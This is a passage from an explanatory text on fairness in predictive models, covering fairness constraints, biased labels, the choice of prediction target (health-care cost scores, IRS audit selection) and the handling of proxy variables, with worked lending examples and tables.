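Instead of training many models and hoping that one has a small disparity, the lender can build a limit into the training. Angelozzi and Arcolezi write the problem as

minimise L(h) subject to Δ(h) ≤ τ

where L(h) is the loss of model h on the training records, Δ(h) is its disparity and τ is the tolerance. If the lender chooses demographic parity and sets τ at 0.05, the approval rates of A and B may differ by at most five points. It could instead add a multiple of the disparity to the loss, which sets a price on disparity without fixing a limit.

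Ordinary training software cannot directly enforce a constraint on approval rates, because it adds up errors record by record and an approval rate is calculated over a whole group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems with different weights on the records.

The lender starts by fitting a model as usual and finds that it approves too few people in group B. It then adds a charge to every approval in A and a discount to every approval in B. The two must balance across the population, so with 60% of applicants in A and 40% in B,

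0.6 × δ(A) + 0.4 × δ(B) = 0

If the charge δ(A) is 0.2, then δ(B) is −0.3. Before the adjustment, the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Only the difference between the penalties for approving and refusing affects the fitting, so that difference becomes the record's weight.

| Record | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
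| A, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B, repaid | −0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| B, defaulted | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The lender refits the model with these weights and measures the gap in approvals again. If the gap still exceeds the tolerance, it raises the penalty and repeats. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player picks the model with the lowest sum of error and penalties, and the other raises the penalty on whichever constraint that model breaks. They proved that the average of the players' moves approaches the best solution.

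These weights resemble the ones from reweighing the training data, but they depend on the gap in the model's own approvals, so the lender can aim for a chosen tolerance. In reweighing, the weights are set without checking what the resulting model does.

The result is a collection of models, and the lender picks one at random for each applicant. Two people with identical files could get different answers, which would be hard to explain to the one who was refused. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a version that yields a single model, but it is somewhat less accurate or slightly exceeds the limit.

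They tested the method on four datasets, predicting income, reoffending, success in the American bar exam and whether people had prestigious jobs. On records not used in training, it removed much or all of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data used to predict job prestige. Training requires data on applicants' groups, though using the finished model does not, so Hooker's complaint about missing labels for protected attributes applies here too.

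### When a constraint makes the model more accurate

A constraint can never improve the fit to the training records, but if the records are wrong, a worse fit to them may be a better fit to the truth. The main theorem of Blum and Stangl (2019), *Recovering from Biased Data*, proves that for certain kinds of fault in the records, the model constrained to satisfy equal opportunity is the best possible one for the true population. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates but, unlike equalized odds, doesn't also require equal false positive rates. Advocates of correcting the data cite the same paper for the other constraints, which fail in it.

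Suppose another lender has 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, and the groups are equally creditworthy. In each group, half are good risks, 80% of whom repay, and half are bad risks, 20% of whom repay. The best rule is to approve the good risks. But the staff wrongly record 40% of group B's repayers as defaulters. Of the 200 good risks in B, 160 repaid, but only 96 are recorded as repaying, which is fewer than half of the 200. A model trained without constraints will therefore refuse everyone in B.

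| Rule | Errors according to the files | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approve good risks in A, refuse all of B | 240 | 320 |
| Approve good risks in both groups | 248 | 200 |
| Refuse everyone | 420 | 500 |
| Approve everyone | 580 | 500 |

Equal opportunity rules out the first of these, which approves 80% of the recorded repayers in A and none in B. The best rule satisfies the constraint even in the faulty files, approving 240 of 300 recorded repayers in A and 96 of 120 in B, or 80% of each. The staff's mistakes left this percentage unchanged because they removed the same proportion of repayers from group B's good and bad risks. Among the rules that satisfy the constraint, the best rule also has the fewest recorded errors. The constraint cuts the true errors from 320 to 200 without requiring the lender to find any of the false defaults.

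The theorem also covers files that have gone missing. Let r be group B's share of the population, and η the chance that a person's outcome differs from the best rule's prediction. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's repayers and defaulters whose files survive, and ν the share of its surviving repayers whom staff record as defaulters. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

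(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition holds when the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone would, and the second holds when it makes fewer than approving everyone would. In the example, the values for the two conditions are 0.344 and 0.664. If group B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold no matter how many of B's files are missing or wrong, as long as some correct ones remain.

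Reweighing the data does less well here. Blum and Stangl showed that it can recover the best rule when either files are missing or labels are wrong, but that it can fail when both happen. Suppose that group B contains 100 people who will certainly repay and 300 who will certainly default. The lender loses the files of 200 defaulters and records 50 of the repayers as defaulters. The remaining 200 files show a repayment rate of 25%, which is the true rate, so reweighing changes nothing, even though half of the repayers are recorded as defaulters.

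### When the guarantee fails

The theorem does not apply to populations whose repayment is too unpredictable. Suppose good risks repaid only 60% of the time and bad risks 40%, and the staff misrecorded half of group B's repayers. Refusing everyone would then produce 400 recorded errors, while the best rule would produce 420, so the constrained model would refuse every applicant in both groups.

The lender can also choose the wrong constraint. In the first example, the best rule approves 20% of the recorded defaulters in A but 37% in B, because many of B's recorded defaulters really repaid. Equalized odds requires these rates to match, so it would forbid the best rule. Equalized odds can recover the best rule when files are missing but not when labels are wrong, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in tests that wrong labels did considerably more damage to fairness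 than missing records. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across all recorded applicants, so it fails if half of group B's good risks are missing from the files, because the best rule then approves half of the recorded applicants in A but only a third in B. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) showed that demographic parity can succeed under other conditions.

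The assumptions about the true population matter most. Blum and Stangl assume that both groups have the same true base rate, that the mistakes fall at random on group B's repayers, and that the lender has unlimited data. As *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) points out, the best rule in this true population is perfectly fair by construction. Blum and Stangl defend equal base rates by citing offences that the groups commit about equally often but for which their arrest rates differ greatly.

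Whether the theorem applies to the original lender depends on the cause of the gap in repayment rates, which the lender cannot determine from its files. If false defaults account for the whole gap, the theorem may apply. If people in group B really repay less often, it doesn't, and a constraint may add true errors. Someone could still defend the constraint on moral grounds, but not by claiming that it improves accuracy.

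Sharma and Deshpande relaxed some of these assumptions. They proved a similar result for any population, provided that the model can pass borderline applicants to a person and that the best rule gives equal true positive rates among the applicants it doesn't pass on. They also found that recovery can fail when the bias compounds over repeated rounds, as might happen if a lender kept retraining on files that its earlier decisions had distorted.

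### New applicants and smaller groups

A model that meets a constraint on its training records may break it on new people, partly because of chance. If a rule would approve 37.5% of everyone in group B, its approval rate in a sample of 400 will typically be two or three percentage points away from that, and in a sample of 100 about five points away. The guarantee that Agarwal and colleagues proved for new applicants weakens in the same way. For most kinds of model, its margin of error doubles when a group is a quarter of the size. Equalized odds requires even more data, because it compares repayers and defaulters separately within each group.

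More records of the same kind will not help if the new applicants come from a different population, or if the training records are faulty in ways that Blum and Stangl's theorem does not cover. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) warns that common remedies, including constraints, often have little practical effect and can worsen the disparity they target. The lender should therefore keep measuring the gap among real applicants after it starts using the model, preferably with labels it has checked.

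Parity between large groups can also hide harm to smaller ones. In the experiment on blond hair, deleting 95% of the weights raised the overall error rate by almost the same proportion for men (24.5%) and women (24.7%). An auditor who compared only the sexes would have missed that the error rate rose by 8% among young men and 49% among older men.

The lender can add the smaller groups to the constraint, as Agarwal and colleagues did in one test by combining sex with race to make four groups. But each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each, so the groups soon become too small for the lender to tell a real gap from noise. Hooker and colleagues suggest using compression itself to find overlooked cases. They compare the predictions of full and pruned networks and give people the pictures on which the two disagree most. This requires no labels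 for age or sex, and the pictures it selects are disproportionately of rare kinds.

A constraint on groups can also be unfair to individuals. Benítez-Peña and colleagues explain that equalising rates between groups often requires a model to treat similar people differently. If the lender's model takes group membership as an input, it may approve someone in group B and refuse someone in group A with the same income, debts and employment. Adding more groups to the constraint does not help the person who was refused.

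## The case for changing what the model is asked to predict

A lender that constrains its approval rates still predicts whether a borrower will repay within three years. Some critics think the worst mistake often lies in choosing that outcome to predict. If the outcome is the wrong one, the lender will refuse the wrong applicants even with accurate records and an algorithm that predicts perfectly.

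Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that defining the target variable requires a judgement that the data cannot settle. An employer wants good employees, but its personnel files don't record who is good. It has to choose something they do record, such as sales or length of service, and each choice favours different applicants. If members of one group tend to leave jobs sooner, a model that predicts length of service will rank them low, even when the records are accurate and nobody is prejudiced. Those ranked low will include people who would have done the work better than the people hired.

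Even "default" has no fixed meaning. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, point out that a lender must decide how many months of missed payments count. Suppose that 30 of the 180 defaulters in group A and 80 of the 200 in group B fell behind but paid in full within four years. If the lender predicts repayment within four years instead of three, the repayment rates become 75% in A and 70% in B, and the gap falls from 20 points to five without any change to the payment records. Whether four years is a better definition depends on what the delay costs the lender, and can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

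### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. They apply such software to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score qualified automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

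Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, target and scores of one, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The model used one year's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the next year's total medical costs.

They then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

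The model nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

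The remedies in the previous two sections would have done little here. More claims records would only have made the cost predictions more accurate, and a constraint to equalise errors in predicted cost would have changed little because those errors were already almost equal. As with the lender's false defaults, the test measures errors against a biased label, so its results are biased too. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes this problem more generally.

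In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions that year, which a hospital cannot know when it calculates the scores.

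### Retraining on another label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the remedy more fairly by training three new models on the hospital's records, changing only the target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

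| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, though the share remained far below 46.5%. The new group accounted for less of the total spending, so the change made the model less useful to a hospital that wanted to find its most expensive patients.

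Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers concluded that the manufacturer did not need a new fitting technique. They call this a change to the data, but the manufacturer changed the specification by choosing a different outcome to predict, without correcting any records.

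### Which unpaid tax to look for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, also has to choose what to predict when it selects people for audit. It does not record race, so in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They used 148 million returns for 2014, about 780,000 of which the IRS had audited.

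One method counts someone with a 0.7 probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap in audit rates if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same names and neighbourhoods. Another method fits a line relating audits to the probabilities, and it overstates the gap if the IRS audits people with high probabilities more often whatever their race. North Carolina's voter records, in which many people state their race, showed errors in both directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. On that basis, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

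Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. It audited Black claimants more often even among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

A claimant can underpay by hiding income or by claiming a credit they aren't entitled to. The IRS designed its main selection program for these returns to detect wrongly claimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues tested the effect of looking for all underpaid tax instead. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which largely avoid the selective labels problem because they include people whom the IRS would not normally have audited. They ranked the claimants in this sample either by a model's predictions or by what the audits had found, then selected returns at the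 actual audit rate of 1.45%.

| Basis for selection | Black claimants selected | Other claimants selected | Average underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the target reversed the gap. The largest underpayments came from people who underreported substantial business income and so seemed to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants were more likely to have claimed a child wrongly (26.6% of returns, compared with 16.3%). Elzayn and colleagues think family structure and the credit's rules partly explain this, since people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

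The target explained only part of the gap. Selecting by actual overclaims would still leave a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in practice. Elzayn and colleagues attribute some of the difference to prediction errors that are larger for Black taxpayers. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more often missing the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

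### Whether someone underpaid, or by how much

Once the agency has chosen which unpaid tax to look for, it can predict whether a person underpaid or by how much. Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing another $500, and a second has a 20% chance of owing another $20,000. A model that predicts whether someone underpaid ranks the first taxpayer higher, but a model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the second taxpayer's expected underpayment is $4,000 and the first's is $400.

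Emily Black, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, studied how the choice of what to predict affects taxpayers with different incomes. When they predicted whether people had underpaid, more flexible models shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the amount underpaid shifted audits towards high incomes and raised more revenue. Standard fairness techniques also reduced some of the differences between income groups, but could make the model perform much worse.

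The same choice seems to matter less for race. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that it drove the racial gap when the target was overclaimed credits. An earlier version of their paper partly attributed the gap to minimising the number of audits that find nothing, but the published version emphasises the pursuit of overclaimed credits.

A new target also changes the auditors' work. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70, against $23.09 for other claimants, whom it can usually audit by post. If the IRS targeted total underpayment, the share of audited claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of auditing claimants would rise almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax detected would be worth much more than the extra cost, but the agency would probably have to do fewer of these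 audits at first. An agency that judged audits only by their return on each dollar spent could gradually go back to cheap audits of poorer people, a risk Emily Black and colleagues also identify.

In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other refundable credits. It also planned to study whether it could audit more business income by mail. Fewer credit audits would spare many people an audit, but if the IRS chose the remaining cases in the same way, Black claimants would probably still be overrepresented among those audited.

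### When nobody has recorded the right outcome

The random audits gave Elzayn and colleagues something close to the outcome they wanted to predict, but most organisations have nothing comparable. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the police record only arrests. To test models against offending rather than arrests, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) had to simulate the offences in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. England had no true grades to compare with its predicted ones in 2020, because it had cancelled the exams.

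A replacement label has errors of its own. A hospital's count of chronic conditions may still understate how ill Black patients are, because it includes only diagnosed conditions and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94). Illness is also only a proxy for what the hospital needs to predict, which is how much each patient would benefit from being enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

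People may also care about several outcomes. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses "omitted payoffs", considerations that matter to a decision-maker but are missing from the predicted label. For example, a tax agency may want to recover money but also to deter evasion and avoid troubling honest people.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues ask what to do when several targets are reasonable and none is obviously right. They imagine a programme with a fixed number of places and call a person "flippable" if another nearly optimal model would change whether that person gets a place. Using data released from the health-care study, they found that the choice of target could change more people's outcomes than the choice among nearly optimal models for a single target. A hospital could combine several targets into one score, but it would have to justify the weight of each.

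Choosing those weights is a policy decision, as is choosing which kind of unpaid tax to pursue. The high audit rate for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit dates to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, which preserved funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. According to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underpayment. Barocas's slides for *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019) present the need to define a problem formally as an opportunity, because it can make the values and goals behind a project explicit. That helps only if the people affected by the decisions can see the definition and object to it.

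### Evidence that a new target is better

An organisation free to choose its target could try several and keep the one whose results it likes. A smaller gap between groups is therefore weak evidence that the new target is better, since a target unrelated to anyone's needs could also narrow the gap.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends checking whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes. In the health-care study, the model trained on chronic conditions and the one trained on total costs can both be checked against avoidable costs, which neither was trained to predict. The results are similar, at 18.2% for the chronic-conditions model and 18.7% for the total-costs model. The hospital would therefore lose little by switching to chronic conditions, but this comparison gives it no reason to switch.

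*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* objects that cost would have passed ordinary validity tests as a target, because it is well measured and tracks the use of care. The test that exposed the problem compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores, using measures that were not part of the label. Laboratory results are especially useful here because they depend less on a doctor's opinion than diagnoses do. The manufacturer's 84% improvement is less persuasive because the manufacturer built health into the label and then measured success by counting chronic conditions.

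A hospital can run some of these comparisons with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. But to learn whether a new label helps patients, the hospital would have to choose some patients for the programme by the old score and some by the new one, then compare how much each group benefited.

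The evidence from the tax study is stronger if the aim is revenue. Predicting total underpayment identified returns with about 70% more unpaid tax on average than predicting overclaimed credits did. It also would not have selected more people who had paid what they owed, because 90.2% of the selected claimants had underpaid, compared with 89.1% under the old target. Someone who thinks the agency's first duty is to prevent wrongful payments could accept these figures and still prefer to predict overclaimed credits.

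If nobody has recorded the outcome an organisation wants to predict, it can at least find out how much its assumptions matter. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models the recorded label and the true outcome separately, along with the process that links them. This improves predictions when the organisation knows a lot about that process. Otherwise, it can vary its assumptions and see how the predictions change. The lender could assume that its staff had wrongly written off 10% of group B's repayers, then 40%, and compare the resulting scores. The woman who scored 0.58 might stay below the 0.60 threshold under the first assumption but pass it under the second. In that case, the lender needs to find out how its staff write off loans before it can defend refusing her.

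## The case for changing which variables the model uses, and how

A lender can choose the right outcome to predict and still use the wrong variables to predict it. Home ownership may help predict repayment partly because owners have savings to fall back on, and partly because most owners belong to group A. A model fitted in the usual way mixes these two reasons. People who favour changing the variables argue that the lender can separate them and keep only the first, without new records, a new target or a new algorithm.

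### Deleting the protected attribute

The common remedy is to delete the protected attribute. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) surveyed eight tools that American police, courts and parole boards use to predict crime or misconduct. None used race, but all used some measure of past crime, which is correlated with race.

To see why deletion can fail, suppose that 400 of the lender's 600 past applicants in group A owned their homes, but only 100 of the 400 in group B did. They repaid as follows.

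| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 296 of 400 (74%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |
| Renters | 124 of 200 (62%) | 141 of 300 (47%) |

In each group, owners repaid 12 points more often than renters. Among people with the same housing, group B repaid 15 points less often than group A. A linear model captures this exactly:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + error

Here Y is 1 for someone who repaid, X is 1 for an owner and G is 1 for a member of group B. The fitted values are b0 = 0.62, b1 = 0.12 and b2 = −0.15. If the lender leaves G out and fits the model again, the weight on X becomes

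b1 + b2d

where d is the slope of G on X. Group B makes up 20% of owners and 60% of renters, so d is −0.4 and the new weight is 0.12 + (−0.15 × −0.4), or 0.18. Economists call the extra 0.06 omitted-variable bias. A third of the weight on home ownership now has nothing to do with how owners and renters differ within either group. It penalises renters because they are more likely to belong to group B.

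Deletion still helps, cutting the difference between the groups' average scores from 20 points to 7.5. It would leave no proxy effect if group membership did not improve the prediction once the lender knew about housing (b2 = 0), or if the groups owned homes at the same rate (d = 0). But accuracy is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. The developers of a tool that predicts violence by psychiatric patients reported that leaving out race made only a trivial difference to accuracy. Race may have added nothing to the prediction, or the other variables may already have contained the same information.

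The lender could also delete the proxies, if it could identify them. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that there is no obvious definition of a racial proxy. The US Parole Commission dropped employment and education from its risk score because they were heavily correlated with race, yet it kept prior convictions.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) quotes a clearer case, in which an insurer finds that members of a Facebook group make more claims. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included people's genetic predisposition to cancer, so membership is purely a proxy. Home ownership is not purely a proxy, because it still predicts repayment within each group. Deleting home ownership from the model would give every applicant the same score of 62%.

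### Estimating with the attribute and predicting without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a remedy in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The lender includes group membership when it fits the model, so the weight on home ownership stays at 0.12. When it scores applicants, it gives them all the same value of G, usually the population average, whatever their actual group. Since 40% of the applicants belong to group B, the score is 0.62 + 0.12X − 0.15 × 0.4, which comes to 68% for owners and 56% for renters.

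| Model | Owner, A and B | Renter, A and B | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group | 74% and 59% | 62% and 47% | 20 points |
| Leaves out group | 71% and 71% | 53% and 53% | 7.5 points |
| Pope and Sydnor | 68% and 68% | 56% and 56% | 5 points |
| Leaves out group and housing | 62% and 62% | 62% and 62% | 0 points |

With a single variable, the correction changes the scores but not the ranking, since owners still come before renters. With more variables, it can also change the ranking. Suppose a high income adds 15 points and is unrelated to group or housing. A renter with a high income ranks below an owner without one when ownership is worth 18 points, but above that owner when ownership is worth 12.

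Pope and Sydnor applied the method to the system American states use to choose which unemployed people to refer for job-search help. They concluded that the method can remove proxy effects while predicting better than a model that excludes the contentious variables. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) connected the same reasoning about omitted variables to machine learning, under the name "train then mask".

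However, the scores no longer match each group's record. Owners in both groups score 68%, but their recorded repayment rate is 74% in group A and 59% in group B. Whether that is a fault depends on what caused the 15-point difference. If the lender's staff produced all of it by recording false defaults in group B, equally often among owners and renters, the corrected model ranks everyone properly. If the difference is real, the lender is accepting some extra defaults to avoid judging people by their group.

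### A test on New York defendants

Yang and Dobbie tried the method on defendants awaiting trial in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They used 264,379 cases in which judges had released Black or white men, of whom 16% of the Black men and 10% of the white men failed to appear in court. They predicted failure to appear from age, current charge, criminal record, earlier failures to appear and the average income of the county of arrest. All these variables were correlated with race, so a rule against using any variable correlated with race would have excluded them all.

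They also tried fitting the model to white defendants only and applying it to everyone. They reasoned that if police arrest Black people more readily, the records of white defendants show more accurately how past offending relates to future conduct. This changed some weights substantially. Ten more years of age lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points in the model fitted to everyone, but by only 1.2 points in the one fitted to white men.

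The table shows what would have happened if the city had released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black men made up 76% of the sample.

| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves out race | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Pope and Sydnor | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted to white men only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

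The correction barely reduced accuracy, but it also added little to what deletion had already achieved. Deletion accounts for 5.9 points of the 6.8-point rise in the Black share. The further gain shrank to 0.4 points when the simulated city released 70% of defendants and to 0.05 points at 90%. At 70%, using the model fitted to white men led to the release of slightly fewer Black defendants than deletion did.

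Yang and Dobbie estimate that, at a release rate of 50%, the corrected model would have released 3,500 more Black defendants citywide. They seem to have applied the 0.92-point gain to all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing. Applying it only to the half that would have ended in release would give about 1,750.

The gain was small because race added only 3.5 points to the predicted risk once the model included the other variables. Leaving race out therefore barely changed their weights. For example, a charge of drunk driving lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points without race in the model and by 6.4 with it. The correction would be larger for a lender whose groups differed more in both repayment and home ownership.

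The method also suits simple models better than complicated ones. The legal scholar Talia Gillis objected that some algorithms select their own variables. She used the lasso, which drops variables that contribute little, and found that it kept race in some random samples of the data and dropped it in others, so the correction would depend on which sample was used. Yang and Dobbie answer that one can subtract from each variable the part that race predicts before giving the remainder to the algorithm.

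With this change, the lender would need to know every new applicant's group, and two people with identical files but different groups would get different scores, which the original method prevents. In the lender's files, a home owner in group A is 0.33 above the group's average for home ownership, and one in group B is 0.75 above. With the same weight of 0.12, the first scores 66% and the second 71%.

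### Deciding which causes may count

Pope and Sydnor's method leaves a five-point gap because group B owns fewer homes. Someone may object to that gap too, on the grounds that earlier lenders refused group B mortgages. In a causal approach, the lender chooses explicitly whether to allow such a gap. The lender draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, decides which paths from group membership to repayment are acceptable, and fits a model that blocks the others.

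Suppose the diagram has a direct path from group to repayment and another through home ownership. The direct path accounts for 15 points of the 20-point gap. The other accounts for five, because ownership adds 12 points and the ownership rates differ by 41.7 points. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed fitting a model as closely as possible to the data while limiting the effect along forbidden paths. If the lender forbids only the direct path, it gets Pope and Sydnor's five-point gap, while forbidding both paths removes the gap entirely.

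*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) describes two starting points for such a decision. A sceptic rejects every causal path from the attribute to the prediction unless it passes through a variable that people accept as a justification. A more permissive person accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. To apply the permissive test, the lender checks whether predictions would change if someone altered the proxy and the variables it affects changed accordingly. If a person's name affects none of the other variables, the lender can pass the test by leaving the name out. But if employers pay people with certain names less, income still carries the effect of the name into the model after the name is deleted.

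Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the idea to one person at a time. A prediction is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group, with all the differences that would have made to their life. For a renter in group B, the lender must ask whether she would have owned a home had she been in group A. If group membership caused the whole difference in ownership, and nobody who owns a home in B would have rented in A, then about 56% of group B's renters would have been owners, but the lender cannot tell from its files which ones. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) says that this kind of analysis requires "a creative identification strategy", meaning a way to use real data to learn about a world that nobody observed.

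People can also dispute the diagram itself, and data will not always settle the dispute. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* gives an example in which one variable causes another and the two always have the same value. They predict the outcome equally well, so an auditor who starts with either one will conclude that it is a proxy for the other.

A deeper objection concerns the attribute at the start of the diagram. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) cites Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that being a woman in a given society consists partly in the expectations and treatment that such a diagram draws as effects of sex. If so, one cannot change a person's sex while holding those things fixed. A researcher can more easily change a proxy, such as the name on an application, and observe how an employer responds, but that experiment measures only the effect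 of the name.

DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, nevertheless defends reasoning about causes, because people rely on it when they justify decisions to one another. His example is a scholarship committee whose data show that physically fit students do well later. Fitness may be a sign of persistence, or of having wealthier parents, who can give their children access to playgrounds and coaching and who also have better contacts with employers. A committee that believes fitness is a sign of persistence should value a handball player from the Bronx as highly as a squash player from Manhattan, but a model that has only found the correlation gives it no reason to.

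### Removing every correlation with the group

While people still disagree about causes, DeDeo offers a simpler standard, which is that the prediction should reveal nothing about the person's group. Many adjusted predictions would meet it, and he looks for the one that loses the least information. He measures the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as data make them easier to tell apart. For an outcome s, a protected attribute w and other variables u, the solution is

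adjusted Pr(s, u, w) = Pr(s, u, w) × Pr(s) / Pr(s | w)

In the lender's files, 62% of all applicants repaid but only 50% of group B did. DeDeo therefore multiplies the predicted probability that someone in group B repays by 0.62 / 0.50, or 1.24, and the probability of default by 0.38 / 0.50, or 0.76. The lender would use the same numbers to reweight its training records, but DeDeo applies them to the model's output. If the lender starts with the scores that use group and rescales the results so that repayment and default add to 100%, a renter in group B goes from 47% to 59% and a renter in group A from 62% to 53%. The average predicted probability of repayment is then about 62% in both groups.

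To make the averages equal, the method scores the two renters differently although their files match. It also requires knowing everyone's group, and it satisfies only demographic parity, so the objections to that measure apply here too. DeDeo regards the method as a benchmark and does not recommend it for every case. He thinks that if forcing independence changes a prediction a great deal, someone should find out which correlations the model was using.

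Ferrara, in work collected in 2026, turned two standards into tests. One checks whether people with identical relevant features rank differently by group. Pope and Sydnor's scores pass, because all owners score alike and so do all renters. The other trains a second model to predict each person's group from how much each variable contributed to their score. If the predictions are more accurate than chance, the scoring model fails, even when the groups' average scores are equal, because it may raise a group's scores through one variable and lower them through another.

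Pope and Sydnor's scores would fail this second test. Someone who saw only the contribution of home ownership could guess "A" for owners and "B" for renters and be right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing "A". A lender could pass only by removing nearly every difference between the groups, including those that many people would accept.

### Race in the kidney equation

DeDeo also notes that a protected attribute can be useful for reasons nobody finds objectionable. If two groups of transplant patients tend to suffer different complications, a hospital that knows a patient's group can choose better candidates from both. Medicine is therefore a hard case for any rule about which variables a model may use, because leaving one out can harm the people the omission was meant to protect.

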